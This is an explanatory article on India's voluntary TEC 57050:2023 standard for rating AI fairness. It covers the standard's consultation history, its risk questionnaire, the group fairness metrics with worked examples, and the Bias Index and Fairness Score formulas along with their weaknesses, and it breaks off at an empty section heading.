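# India's TEC 57050:2023 Standard for Assessing and Rating the Fairness of AI Systems

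## What the standard is and how it was drafted

TEC 57050:2023 is a voluntary Indian standard for assessing and rating how fairly an artificial intelligence (AI) system treats groups of people. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of India's Department of Telecommunications, released it on 7 July 2023 under the title *Fairness Assessment and Rating of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The 55-page document describes a procedure that either a developer or an outside auditor can carry out.

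OpenGov Asia, a news site on public-sector technology, describes TEC as India's recognised standards-setting organisation for telecommunications and related information technology, covering the equipment, networks, systems and services in the country's telecom network. The fairness standard reaches well beyond TEC's usual telecom work. In the announcement that began the work, reproduced in Indian Bureaucracy's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ Machine Learning Systems*, TEC listed healthcare, agriculture, finance, defence and surveillance among the fields already using AI. It also predicted that fairness checks would become a legal requirement once public administration or the courts relied on such systems. India had no general AI law that could include such a requirement. Two weeks after the standard was published, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) still found no overarching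 framework for the use of AI in the country, according to its *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023).

### What the standard means by bias

Amazon once built a system that shortlisted job applicants from their résumés. By 2015 the company had noticed that the system's ratings favoured men for technical posts such as software developer. In *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022) trace this bias to the training data. Most of the résumés came from men because Amazon had mostly hired men, and the system learned that pattern without anyone writing a rule against women.

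In this example gender is the protected attribute, the characteristic by which an assessor groups people to compare how the system treats them. Men are the privileged group, which the assessor expects the system to favour, and women are the unprivileged group, which the assessor expects it to disadvantage. In India the list of protected attributes has to be longer than the usual race, gender and age. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026), a paper on a software tool for the standard, lists caste, region and economic background as ways social structure gets into training data. TRAI similarly says that data on creditworthiness can carry the influence of caste, gender and income, and that a model trained on it can pass that influence on.

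Group fairness compares outcomes between whole groups, such as men and women, rather than checking that two applicants who differ only in gender get the same result. Agarwal and colleagues use group fairness in their 2022 paper, but acknowledge that averaging over a group may misrepresent what happens to the individuals in it. They also say that a fair system need not produce equal representation everywhere, since real differences between groups can be legitimate. Someone therefore has to investigate a measured gap between groups and judge whether it is justified.

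Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025) say in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* that the standard concentrates on supervised learning with tabular data, and they propose extending it to images, free text and large language models. Tabular data is data in rows and columns, such as a recruiter's spreadsheet with one row per applicant and columns for degree and years of experience. Supervised learning means training a model on examples labelled with the correct answers, such as past applicants marked "hired" or "not hired". A hiring model that works from the spreadsheet is clearly within the standard's scope, but one that reads résumés as running text, as Amazon's did, fits much less well.

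In their 2025 paper, Agarwal and colleagues describe an assessment with three steps. The assessor first uses a questionnaire to rate the risk of bias as high, medium or low. The next step is to choose fairness metrics, which measure how differently the system treats two groups, and a threshold for each. Finally, the assessor tests the system against these metrics and thresholds. The results can be used to calculate a Bias Index for each protected attribute and a single Fairness Score for the whole system.

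### Policy background and the call for inputs

TEC cited two pieces of government policy when it announced the project. One is the National Digital Communications Policy of 2018, which TEC read as a mandate to bring AI into wider use. This is a rather weak basis for a fairness standard, because the AI provision that TRAI quotes from the policy is about engineering goals. It calls for using AI and big data to improve service quality, spectrum management, network security and reliability.

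The other source, work by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, fits the standard much better. NITI Aayog published a national AI strategy in June 2018 under the slogan "AI for All", and guidelines for responsible AI were one of its four recommendations. In 2021 it followed with a two-part paper setting out seven principles, two of which, equality and "inclusivity and non-discrimination", directly concern fairness. According to TRAI's summary, the paper also argued that regulation should increase with the likelihood of harm, and that governments may leave companies to regulate themselves where the risk looks low. The standard is voluntary and begins by grading risk, which is consistent with that advice. NITI Aayog had not provided a way to measure whether a given system met the principles.

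TEC opened its consultation with a letter dated 22 February 2022. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records the closing date as 8 March, two weeks later. Business Standard's *TEC seeks inputs for norms to address social, legal issues* (2022) appeared on 26 February, ten days before the deadline. In its statement, TEC described the assessment as voluntary. It said products would be more credible if "a neutral government agency such as TEC" had assessed and certified them, and that start-ups and small firms would especially benefit.

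According to NASSCOM (2022), the trade association of India's software and services companies, TEC asked how to classify AI systems for a fairness assessment, what types of bias they show, which fairness metrics companies already used, and how an assessor should handle a company's code and training data.

NASSCOM answered those questions but concluded that the concept of fairness was not yet clear enough for anyone to prescribe standards, even voluntary ones. It argued that fairness is a normative idea with no agreed definition. A definition based on equality (everyone gets the same) can be unsuitable where equity (people get what they need to succeed) is the sensible goal. Perceptions of fairness also differ between cultures, and no Indian government body had adopted an official definition.

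The second industry body to reply was BSA, also known as the Business Software Alliance or The Software Alliance, which represents large software firms including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Adobe. Its submission of 25 March 2022, which BSA (2023) attached to its later comments, was more supportive of the project and proposed a different approach. BSA wanted TEC to guide companies through impact assessments, in which a company documents the risks of a system and what it has done about them, and to let the company choose the metrics. It offered its own published framework as a model. BSA also noted that TEC's consultation paper had acknowledged the well-known problem that a system generally cannot satisfy all of the many mathematical measures of fairness at once.

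### Avinash Agarwal and the scoring method

BSA addressed both of its submissions to Avinash Agarwal, then deputy director general for convergence and broadcasting at TEC. He was also the lead author of the 2022 paper that retells the Amazon case. His co-authors were Harsh Agarwal of the software company Adobe and Nihaarika Agarwal of the Manipal Institute of Technology. The paper is dated 19 January 2022, about five weeks before the call for inputs. It proposed the Bias Index, the Fairness Score and a standard procedure for third parties to issue fairness certificates. The 2025 paper by Agarwal and colleagues confirms that the standard's two combined scores come from the 2022 paper.

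When TEC asked the industry which metrics it used, the official receiving the answers had already published a detailed proposal. Standards bodies often start from an expert's draft, and there is nothing improper in that, but the earlier proposal helps explain why the scoring survived the objections below. Agarwal is an author of the 2022 proposal, the 2025 description of the standard and the 2026 paper on a tool for applying it, so praise for the standard in any of them is not independent.

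In their 2022 paper, Agarwal and colleagues argue for a single score so that systems can be compared. Users may otherwise pick different metrics, and then nobody can tell which of two systems is fairer. The researchers want one scale that a buyer without technical staff can rely on. They also warn against inflexible thresholds, because the meaning of the numbers depends on context. Industry comments on the draft were largely about these two aims, a common scale and room for context.

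### The draft of December 2022 and the industry's comments

TEC issued the draft, numbered TEC 57050:2022, on 29 December 2022. BSA replied on 27 January 2023. It supported the draft's aim and voluntary status but asked for substantial changes.

BSA wanted the standard to apply only to high-risk systems. It argued, for example, that a speech-to-text tool should not face the same requirements as AI that assists in an operating theatre. BSA observed that TEC, in the draft's section on scope, raised the need to identify which kinds of system the assessment would cover but never returned to it.

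BSA's more fundamental objection was that the draft was too prescriptive. It wrote that TEC had laid down how to score and test for bias even though the draft accepted that the right metric depends on the use. BSA expected this to add costs and make compliance checks very complex. It asked TEC to describe the factors a company should weigh when choosing metrics, and not to require products to pass an assessment before going on sale. It separately opposed third-party audits, an objection that bears on who may certify a system.

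This objection has some merit, because a fixed scoring method can lead an assessor to choose numbers that suit the formula rather than the case. But if every company selects and weighs its own metrics, as BSA prefers, the results reflect each company's choices as much as its systems, and they can't be compared in the way TEC wanted. BSA's members also sell the products that would be rated, so it has an interest in flexibility.

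The request to separate developers from deployers is harder to fault. BSA said the draft did not make clear what each had to do. A developer designs or produces a system, and a deployer adopts and uses it. The developer can describe the training data but generally cannot see how customers use the product. The deployer sees the outputs and hears the complaints. In the recruitment example, the software company could account for the résumés it had trained the tool on, but only the employer would know that it had begun using the tool for a kind of job the training data did not cover.

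BSA also asked TEC to align the text with emerging international standards, so that Indian companies would not have to follow rules inconsistent with those abroad. It called the draft's definition of machine learning too brief and pointed to existing definitions from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It noted that TEC used "AI lifecycle" in several places without explaining it or naming the stages.

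NASSCOM's comments, published on 10 February 2023, were more favourable than those of the year before. NASSCOM (2023) said that TEC had taken a good approach and that the industry needed uniform metrics. It also suggested that products could carry a label based on their fairness score to inform end users. It repeated its earlier doubt in a narrower form, saying that the draft might not apply across all sectors because fairness depends on the sector and the use. It said TEC should treat the draft as the start of joint testing with companies and regulators.

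Most of its nine recommendations follow from that. NASSCOM asked for a glossary, illustrations and worked cases from several sectors to show how the metrics apply. It wanted TEC to test the draft in telecommunications with TRAI, and to work with the securities regulator SEBI and the central bank, the RBI, on sandboxes (supervised trials) in which companies could test AI products before launch. It also proposed applying the draft to the government's own systems, naming Digi Yatra, which uses face recognition to check passengers through airports, and the Faceless Assessment scheme for income tax. A smaller request was to remove the notes under the risk checklist because they might prejudice an auditor.

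### What changed in the final version

TEC released the final standard about five months later. OpenGov Asia reports that TEC drew on stakeholder consultations and expert advice, but does not name the experts. It is not known which of the industry's requests changed the text, and descriptions of the final standard allow only a rough comparison with those requests.

BSA seems to have lost on its main point, since the 2025 paper by Agarwal and colleagues presents the Bias Index and the Fairness Score as distinctive features of the standard. The choice of metrics and thresholds still depends on the use case. According to the paper, the standard covers medium- and low-risk systems as well as high-risk ones, and the level of risk determines how demanding the assessment is. This grading was probably not a concession to BSA, because the draft already contained criteria for high risk, which BSA quoted.

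The treatment of the AI lifecycle is the part most likely to have changed from the draft. BSA had complained that the draft named no lifecycle stages at which to assess fairness, and the same paper lists data collection, model training, validation and deployment, but this list may be the paper's own interpretation. The paper's summary of the standard does not mention separate duties for developers and deployers, a glossary or sector examples. Because the summary is little more than a page long, these omissions are only weak evidence of whether the standard includes them.

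NASSCOM suggested trials on two government systems. Income tax records are mostly tabular, which suits the standard's focus, but a trial on Digi Yatra would have been awkward because it works on images of faces. In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues were still proposing methods for images as an addition to the standard.

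## Rating the risk of bias and choosing metrics and thresholds

Suppose an Indian phone operator uses a model to decide which applicants can have a contract without paying a deposit. The operator trained the model on a table of past customers, with one row per person and a label showing whether that person had paid their bills. The standard focuses on this kind of system, which uses supervised learning with tabular data. To check whether the model treats women as well as men, an assessor first rates the risk of bias, then decides what to measure and how large a gap between the two groups to accept.

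### The six dimensions

Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain that TEC looks at six dimensions of fairness. The table shows how they apply to the phone operator's model.

| Dimension | What TEC distinguishes | The phone operator's model |
|---|---|---|
| Type of bias | Pre-existing, technical, emergent | All three are possible |
| Data | Tables, text, images, audio, video | A table |
| Model | Supervised, semi-supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning; open, grey or closed box | Supervised; a closed box if the operator bought it and cannot inspect it |
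| System component | Data, model, interfaces, pipeline, infrastructure | Includes the application form as well as the model |
| Lifecycle stage | Data collection, training, validation, deployment | Trained, and about to go into use |
| Risk | High, medium, low | The result of the questionnaire |

Pre-existing bias comes from inequities reflected in the training data, for instance if the operator's shops used to turn women away. Technical bias comes from the design or training of the model, as when developers tune it for overall accuracy on data about mostly male customers. Emergent bias appears when the model is used in a new setting, such as villages when it was trained on city customers. An audit of the training data might uncover the shops' past discrimination, but not a problem that begins only when the operator expands into the countryside.

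The component dimension matters because some people may never reach the model. An English-only application form would deter many potential applicants, and a metric computed only on those who applied would not capture that loss.

### The bias risk questionnaire

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes the standard's first step as a self-assessment questionnaire about risks from a system's components, data types and models. Agarwal and colleagues include the system's operating environment as another source of risk. Neither paper reproduces the questions or explains how the answers determine a high, medium or low rating.

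*A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment*, by Avinash Agarwal and Harsh Agarwal (2022), gives a better idea of the likely style of question. It is dated a week before TEC issued its draft. Its checklists are not the standard's questionnaire, but they cover similar topics. They include questions about how old the data is, whether the conditions under which it was collected still hold, and whether cleaning it would remove many records from one part of the population. For example, the phone operator might delete every row with no credit history, and so delete far more women than men.

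BSA quoted three signs of high risk from the December 2022 draft: AI that may seriously harm people's safety and security, AI that may significantly affect their eligibility for "certain benefits", and AI that "aims to materially address existing societal biases". The third sign covers systems that try to correct discrimination, which do particular damage if they discriminate themselves. The phone operator's rating would depend on whether "benefits" means only welfare payments, which would exclude a deposit waiver, or any advantage a person can apply for, which would make the model high-risk.

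These signs all concern a system's effects on people, whereas the questionnaire, as the TEC officials describe it, concerns how bias enters the system. A carelessly built ringtone recommender, for example, is quite likely to be biased but can do little harm. It is unclear how the final standard weighs the likelihood of bias against the harm it would do.

NASSCOM's objection to the notes under the draft's risk checklist is plausible. For example, a note linking old data with high risk might lead an auditor to tick "high" without checking whether the data still describes current customers. But without notes, two auditors may read the same question differently, and NASSCOM wanted more explanation elsewhere in the draft.

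According to Agarwal and colleagues, the risk level helps determine what test data the assessor needs, how much the data should vary and what limits are acceptable, but they give no figures. For the phone operator, a high rating would presumably mean testing on applicants from more regions and income groups, and accepting only smaller gaps between them. A company that fills in its own questionnaire can therefore get an easier test by understating its risk, so an outside auditor would do well to check the answers before relying on the level.

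### How Nishpaksh scores the risk

Prakash and colleagues turned this step into a web form in their software tool, Nishpaksh. The user rates seven domains from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high risk):

- **Data:** collection, preparation, labelling and splitting.
- **Model:** design, training and performance for each group.
- **Pipeline and infrastructure:** data leakage, and whether efficiency has taken priority over fairness.
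- **Interface and integration:** barriers that keep particular groups from using the system.
- **Deployment:** differences between the training data and the data the system meets in use.
- **Human in the loop:** whether staff who oversee decisions reduce bias or amplify it.
- **Whole system:** error rates and bias along the user's path from start to finish.

The tool uses the five-point scale, while the standard has three levels. Prakash and colleagues say their questionnaire could inform later standards on grading AI risk.

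The tool combines the ratings into a weighted composite score, but the paper does not give the weights, which could greatly affect the result. With equal weights, a system rated 5 (very high risk) for its training data and 2 (low risk) for everything else would average 2.4, between low and medium.

The rating criteria are rather uneven. The scale runs up to "very high", but the criteria stop at "high" and include a "medium-high" that the scale lacks. To count as high-risk, a model must be highly vulnerable to adversarial manipulation (deliberate attempts to fool it) and have significantly different error rates between groups. The assessor often won't know those error rates until the testing step. Most of the other criteria describe how carefully the developer worked, so a hospital could give a low risk rating to a well-built model for sorting emergency patients, even though the model's mistakes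 might kill people. That model would have counted as high-risk under the signs listed in the draft.

### Four fairness metrics

The assessor next chooses fairness metrics to suit the system's use. In their 2022 proposal, Agarwal and colleagues recommend using several, because a single metric may miss bias. To compute any of them, the assessor must decide which outcome counts as favourable, such as approval for the phone operator's system or not being flagged for a fraud detection system.

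Suppose the assessor tests the operator's model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 600 | 600 |
| Creditworthy and approved | 540 | 450 |
| Other applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 80 | 40 |
| All approvals | 620 | 490 |

**Statistical parity difference** (SPD) is the gap between the two groups' approval rates, and its ideal value is 0:

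$$SPD = P(\text{approved} \mid \text{woman}) - P(\text{approved} \mid \text{man}) = 0.49 - 0.62 = -0.13$$

Statistical parity can be measured without knowing which applicants were creditworthy, so it suits cases where the assessor has no trustworthy record of this. It misleads when the groups differ for a legitimate reason. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which a sound model should predict more often for women than for men.

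**Disparate impact** (DI) compares the same two rates as a ratio, with an ideal value of 1:

$$DI = \frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{woman})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{man})} = \frac{0.49}{0.62} \approx 0.79$$

The ratio can reveal a gap that looks small as a difference. In a health insurer's data on customers' interest in vehicle insurance, Agarwal and colleagues found a statistical parity difference between women and men of only -0.034, but a disparate impact of 0.75. These figures imply that about 10% of the women and 14% of the men were interested. They concluded that the data showed no significant gender bias, which fits the difference but not the ratio. When outcomes are very rare, the ratio can instead exaggerate a gap. For example, if two per thousand women and four per thousand men are approved, the ratio is 0.5.

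**Equal opportunity difference** (EOD) looks only at people who deserved approval. It is the gap in true positive rates (TPR), with an ideal value of 0:

$$EOD = TPR_{\text{women}} - TPR_{\text{men}} = \frac{450}{600} - \frac{540}{600} = -0.15$$

A creditworthy woman therefore has a 75% chance of approval and a creditworthy man a 90% chance. This gap is probably the most natural complaint against the operator, but checking it takes a large set of past cases with correct labels. The operator knows whether the people it accepted paid their bills, but it can only guess whether the people it refused were creditworthy. The metric also ignores undeserved approvals, so it would still be 0 if the model approved creditworthy men and women at the same rate but approved every uncreditworthy man and no uncreditworthy woman.

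**Average odds difference** (AOD) takes in those mistaken approvals. It is the mean of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate (FPR), the share of undeserving cases that the model approves. Its ideal value is 0:

$$AOD = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(FPR_{\text{women}} - FPR_{\text{men}}) + (TPR_{\text{women}} - TPR_{\text{men}})\right]$$

$$AOD = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.10 - 0.20) + (0.75 - 0.90)\right] = -0.125$$

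The average odds difference suits an assessor who trusts the labels and cares about both kinds of error, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If the operator's model had wrongly approved 140 women instead of 40, the metric would be 0, though creditworthy women would be no better off.

Agarwal and colleagues got a similar result in an experiment on German credit records. After they balanced the training data by sex, the average odds difference shrank from -0.101 to -0.039, and they reported that balancing had addressed the gender bias. But the gap in false positive rates had grown from 0.133 to 0.167, and the gap in true positive rates from 0.068 to 0.089. The true positive gap had also changed direction, so the two gaps partly cancelled out in the average. Nishpaksh includes equalized odds, which avoids this problem by adding the two gaps without their signs. For the phone operator,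 it comes to 0.25.

An assessor also has to state the order of the groups, because it can affect whether a ratio passes a threshold and how much it adds to the Bias Index. All the phone-contract figures put women first, but Prakash and colleagues put the privileged group first. Their order would change a difference of -0.13 to 0.13, which is just as far from the ideal value of 0. But it would change a disparate impact of 0.79 to 1.27, which is 0.27 from the ideal value of 1 instead of 0.21.

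### Why the metrics conflict

In the test above men and women were equally creditworthy, and all four metrics pointed the same way. Now suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women are creditworthy, and that the model has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for both groups. Equal opportunity difference and average odds difference are both exactly 0. The approval rates are:

$$\text{Men: } 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

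$$\text{Women: } 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$$

The statistical parity difference is -0.16 and the disparate impact is 0.72. Whenever both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), the gap in approval rates equals the gap in creditworthiness multiplied by (TPR − FPR), here -0.2 × 0.8. The approval gap disappears only if the groups are equally creditworthy or if the model approves uncreditworthy applicants as often as creditworthy ones, which would make it useless.

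The operator could equalize the approval rates by approving more women or fewer men. Approving every creditworthy woman would bring the women's rate only to 40%, so reaching the men's 58% would also mean approving 30% of the women who are not creditworthy. Lowering the men's rate to 42% would mean refusing more than a third of creditworthy men.

Which metric should take priority depends mainly on whether the assessor believes the 60% and 40% figures reflect real ability to pay. If they do, equal opportunity is the better guide. But women may look less creditworthy because household bills are in their husbands' names, and then a metric that relies on those records repeats the error in them. The gap in approval rates is at least a reason to check the records. An assessor needs knowledge of the sector to settle this, which is a good argument for the worked sector examples that NASSCOM requested.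 Nishpaksh lets users select different metrics and thresholds for different sectors, such as healthcare and recruitment, but Prakash and colleagues do not publish a list of which metrics go with which sector.

### Caste, region and their proxies

The assessor has to repeat these calculations for every protected attribute. Agarwal and Agarwal name gender, race, caste and religion as common ones and say the list depends on the application. In telecommunications, Agarwal and colleagues warn of unequal network access by geography and device type, so region belongs on the phone operator's list.

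Caste is harder to test because the operator probably never asks for it. It can still affect decisions through proxies, which are other columns from which the model can learn much of what it would have learned from the missing attribute. A surname often indicates caste, a postal code indicates region, and the price of a handset gives some indication of income. To measure the effect, the assessor needs to know the caste of at least a sample of applicants, perhaps volunteers, even though the model should never receive it. Prakash and colleagues list proxy detection among Nishpaksh's features but do not explain how it works.

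Agarwal and Agarwal took a loan model trained on the German credit records and imagined using it in an Asian country. The model appeared fair on the metrics, but this result was misleading because the data was old, came from a very different society, and lacked demographic details that the new country would have needed as protected attributes.

The assessor's choice of groups can also hide a gap. Suppose the operator approves 60% of applicants from privileged castes, 56% of 750 applicants from the Other Backward Classes and 40% of 250 from the Scheduled Castes. The last two are official categories of disadvantaged communities. An assessor who merges them finds an approval rate of 52% and a statistical parity difference of -0.08. For the Scheduled Castes alone, the difference is -0.20. In their experiment on American census data, Agarwal and colleagues grouped everyone who was not white together.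 They also checked each attribute separately because combinations are difficult to test. A check like this could miss a bias specific to women of one caste. They acknowledge that someone could manipulate the choice of attributes and groups to get a favourable result, and leave the problem to further research.

### Setting the thresholds

Published accounts of the final standard give no fixed thresholds. Agarwal and colleagues write about setting thresholds for the particular use, and Agarwal and Nene say this step helps developers set benchmarks for testing.

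In their 2022 proposal, Agarwal and colleagues used a band of 10% either side of the ideal value, and suggested narrowing it where bias is intolerable and widening it where bias matters little. For comparison, they cited the American four-fifths rule of 1978, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as adverse impact. They took this as a tolerance of 20%. The table applies limits of 0.1 and 0.2 to the phone operator's original test.

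| Metric | Value | Limit of 0.1 | Limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | -0.13 | Fail | Pass |
| Disparate impact | 0.79 | Fail | Fail |
| Equal opportunity difference | -0.15 | Fail | Pass |
| Average odds difference | -0.125 | Fail | Pass |

With the wider limit, the operator would need to approve only six more women to pass on everything. The four-fifths rule is also a poor guide for the other three metrics, because it limits a ratio rather than a difference. The rule allows a gap of about 12 percentage points when men's approval rate is 62%, but only 2 points when it is 10%. A limit of 0.2 on the difference would let the operator approve 10% of men and no women.

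Agarwal and Agarwal want developers and service providers to set thresholds at the planning stage, before anyone collects data. This lets a company choose the standard its own system must meet. Agarwal and Agarwal suggest that governments and sector regulators could publish benchmarks instead, and that public buyers could require them. In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues preferred a fixed band for the sake of comparison, which is hard to reconcile with adjusting the band's width for each use.

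Without outside benchmarks, disclosure is the main protection against a lenient choice. An operator that had already seen its results could set the limit at 0.15, drop disparate impact and pass on the three remaining metrics. Agarwal and Agarwal would have developers document why they chose their metrics and make the record available to outside auditors. Their checklist also includes a question about how the developers decided the limits. If the operator had dated that record before the test, an auditor could see whether the operator had changed the metrics or limits afterwards. The auditor would still have to judge whether the original limit was reasonable.

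## Testing a system and calculating its fairness score

Once the metrics and limits are recorded, the assessor can test the system. According to Agarwal and Nene, the standard's third step includes a review of how the developer built the system, measurements on its data and model, and tests of how it behaves in different scenarios. The standard also provides a template for reporting the outcome. The 2022 paper by Agarwal and colleagues describes a more detailed procedure for the data and model tests, though it is unclear how closely the final standard follows it.

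### The testing sequence

The assessor starts with the training data. Agarwal and Agarwal point out that developers who rely on a model's outputs to detect unfairness find it late, when it costs more to correct. The 2022 procedure applies statistical parity difference and disparate impact to the labels in the training table. Suppose that 80% of the men and 74% of the women among the phone operator's past customers are labelled "paid". The difference is -0.06 and the ratio is 0.93, so the data passes if the limit is 0.1. The model trained on this data still approved women 13 percentage points less often than men, a gap the assessor would find only by testing the model.

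Both metrics compare rates, so their values would not change if the table covered 9,000 men and only 100 women with the same rates. The assessor therefore has to check separately that each group is large enough and that its records are complete. Agarwal and Agarwal warn that data on some groups is less complete or accurate than data on others.

For the model test, the assessor runs the system on cases that the developer did not use for training and compares its decisions with the correct answers. The 2022 procedure uses equal opportunity difference, average odds difference and equal mis-opportunity difference, which is the gap in false positive rates. The precision of the results depends heavily on the number of cases. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the operator's approval gap of 13 points has a margin of error of about 4 points at the usual 95% confidence level, so the true gap could be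 as small as 9 points, which is within the limit. With 100 people in each group, the margin would be about 14 points and the test would show very little. Prakash and colleagues' software tool, Nishpaksh, calculates such margins.

Some developers will refuse to share their training data. The 2022 procedure then allows the assessor to skip the data test, as long as the certificate discloses this. The assessor then needs a test set with as little bias as possible, so that any gap in the results can be attributed to the system. The operator's test set meets this condition because 600 of the 1,000 people in each group are creditworthy. But a test set balanced this way may be quite different from the actual applicants.

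Scenario testing looks for problems that could appear in real use. In their 2025 paper, Agarwal and colleagues say it should take place before and after deployment, but they do not list any scenarios. If the phone operator planned to expand into villages, an assessor could repeat the test on village applicants alone. The assessor could also delete the credit history of some test applicants, since many villagers have none, and see whether women lose more approvals than men. The 2022 procedure also recommends periodic checks, because a system that keeps learning from new cases can become biased after it has passed.

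The last task is to fill in the outcome report. Agarwal and Nene mention the template but don't describe its fields. Prakash and colleagues say their tool's reports follow TEC's template, and these reports contain details of the model, its risk category, the scores and the full questionnaire answers. BSA considered the outcome report in the 2022 draft too prescriptive, but a fixed layout makes it harder for a company to leave out an unfavourable metric.

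### The Bias Index and the Fairness Score

The Bias Index measures how far the metrics for one protected attribute are from their ideal values. In the 2022 paper, Agarwal and colleagues define it for attribute $i$ as:

$$BI_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(M_{ij} - M'_j\right)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of metrics, $M_{ij}$ is the measured value of metric $j$ for attribute $i$, and $M'_j$ is the ideal value of that metric, which is 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio. The Fairness Score combines the Bias Indices of all $m$ attributes:

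$$FS = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} BI_i^2}$$

A system with no measured bias has a Bias Index of 0 for every attribute and a Fairness Score of 1. Squaring gives large gaps more weight than small ones. It also removes the sign, so the Bias Index is the same whether a gap favours men or women.

These formulas are consistent with what is known of the standard. According to the 2025 paper, the standard's Bias Index compares several metrics with their ideal values, and its Fairness Score combines the indices into one number that is close to 1 for a fair system. The paper does not give the formulas.

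Although the standard's title includes the word "rating", neither the 2025 paper nor Agarwal and Nene mention grades or a pass mark. The 2022 paper proposed counting a system as unbiased on an attribute if the Bias Index was no more than 0.1, and as fair overall if the Fairness Score was at least 0.9. These cut-offs can't be assumed to be TEC's official pass marks.

### Scoring the phone-contract model

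With the statistical parity, equal opportunity and average odds differences from the operator's test, in that order, the Bias Index for gender is:

$$BI_{\text{gender}} = \sqrt{\frac{(-0.13)^2 + (-0.15)^2 + (-0.125)^2}{3}} \approx 0.135$$

Suppose the same three metrics are -0.04, -0.03 and -0.02 when the assessor compares rural applicants with urban ones. The Bias Index for region is then 0.031, and the Fairness Score is:

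$$FS = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{0.135^2 + 0.031^2}{2}} \approx 0.90$$

The unrounded score is 0.902, so the model narrowly counts as fair by the 2022 cut-off, even though it fails the same paper's cut-off for gender. If the assessor had tested gender alone, the score would have been 0.865.

The operator can raise the score further without changing the model. If the assessor adds two attributes on which the model shows no gap, perhaps religion and marital status, the Fairness Score rises to 0.93, although the model treats women no better than before. In general, if only one of $m$ attributes shows any bias, the score is $1 - BI/\sqrt{m}$. A model with a Bias Index of 0.2 for caste would therefore score 0.9 if the assessor also tested three attributes with no gap. This is a rather awkward property because the assessor might have good reasons to test more attributes, and doing so usually makes the check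 more thorough.

The Bias Index also depends on which metrics the assessor chooses and how they are calculated. Adding disparate impact to the gender metrics raises the gender Bias Index from 0.135 to 0.157 if the assessor divides the women's approval rate by the men's, or to 0.177 if the assessor divides the men's rate by the women's, as Prakash and colleagues do. The second ratio has no upper limit. If the operator approved 60% of men and 10% of women, the ratio would be 6, which is 5 above its ideal value of 1, and the Fairness Score for gender would be negative.

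Overlapping metrics also count the same gap more than once. Average odds difference already includes the gap in true positive rates, so an assessor who adds equal opportunity difference gives that gap extra weight, even without setting any weights explicitly.

Prakash and colleagues also change the formula by measuring distance from the results of a baseline model trained to be fair, rather than from the ideal values used in the 2022 paper. A model as biased as the baseline would then get a perfect score, and a fairer model would lose points.

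Two Fairness Scores are therefore comparable only if the assessors used the same attributes, groups, metrics and conventions, and similar test data. The operator's figures suggest that the score can't be used to compare systems assessed with different metrics, although the 2022 paper says it can. A buyer choosing between two products would learn more from the Bias Index for each attribute and the metrics behind it.

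### The 2022 experiments

For the 2022 paper, Agarwal and colleagues tested the scores on American census records from 1994 (the Adult data), the German credit records and the health insurance data. The model had to predict whether each person in the Adult data earned more than $50,000 a year, and whether each borrower in the German data was a good or bad risk.

The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 85% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. They also made balanced versions of the Adult and German data. For the Adult data, they added artificial records and removed real ones until both groups had the same number of favourable outcomes. The table gives the results, with a dash where they did not test an attribute.

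| Dataset and version | Bias Index, race | Bias Index, gender | Bias Index, marital status | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 0.186 | 0.311 | 0.495 | 0.646 |
| Adult, balanced by gender | 0.200 | 0.045 | 0.472 | 0.703 |
| Adult, balanced by race | 0.049 | 0.304 | 0.521 | 0.651 |
| Adult, balanced by marital status | 0.165 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.891 |
| German Credit, original | – | 0.104 | – | 0.896 |
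| German Credit, balanced by sex | – | 0.086 | – | 0.914 |
| Health insurance, original | – | 0.112 | – | 0.888 |

The scores respond to large changes in the data. Marital status has by far the highest Bias Index in the original Adult data, and balancing it raises the Fairness Score much more than balancing gender or race. Balancing marital status also reduces the Bias Index for gender and race, probably because men in the data are much more likely to be married than women. The researchers write that balancing one attribute tends to reduce bias in others, but balancing by gender slightly increases the index for race, and balancing by race increases the index for marital status.

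Scoring the data and the model separately makes the improvements less convincing. Each Bias Index in the table combines two metrics from the training data (statistical parity difference and disparate impact) with three from the model's predictions. Balancing the training data by an attribute sets the two data metrics to their ideal values, so the index would fall even if the model did not change.

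For German Credit, the Bias Index calculated from only the three prediction metrics is 0.104 before balancing and 0.112 afterwards. The model became slightly less fair by this measure, while its Fairness Score rose from 0.896 to 0.914 and crossed the cut-off. When the researchers balanced the Adult data by race, the prediction-only index for race roughly doubled, from 0.029 to 0.063, while the published index fell from 0.186 to 0.049. Balancing by gender and by marital status did make the predictions fairer on those attributes. An assessor could avoid this confusion by reporting separate indices for the data and the model.

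The health insurance result is a problem for the 0.9 cut-off. The researchers had found no significant gender bias in this data, but its score of 0.888 is below the cut-off and also below the score of the original German Credit data, which they considered biased. The score is low almost entirely because of disparate impact, without which it would be 0.981.

Agarwal and colleagues say that the experiments validate the two scores and the procedure. The experiments show that the calculation works on ordinary datasets and picks out a strongly biased attribute, but not that 0.9 separates fair systems from unfair ones, which would take an independent judgement of which systems were fair. All seven runs used the same type of model, none tested caste or region, and the results have no margins of error. The German Credit data has only 1,000 records, so the original version's test covered about 150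 people, and a handful of them could explain the small differences between the two versions.

### Why the standard covers only tables

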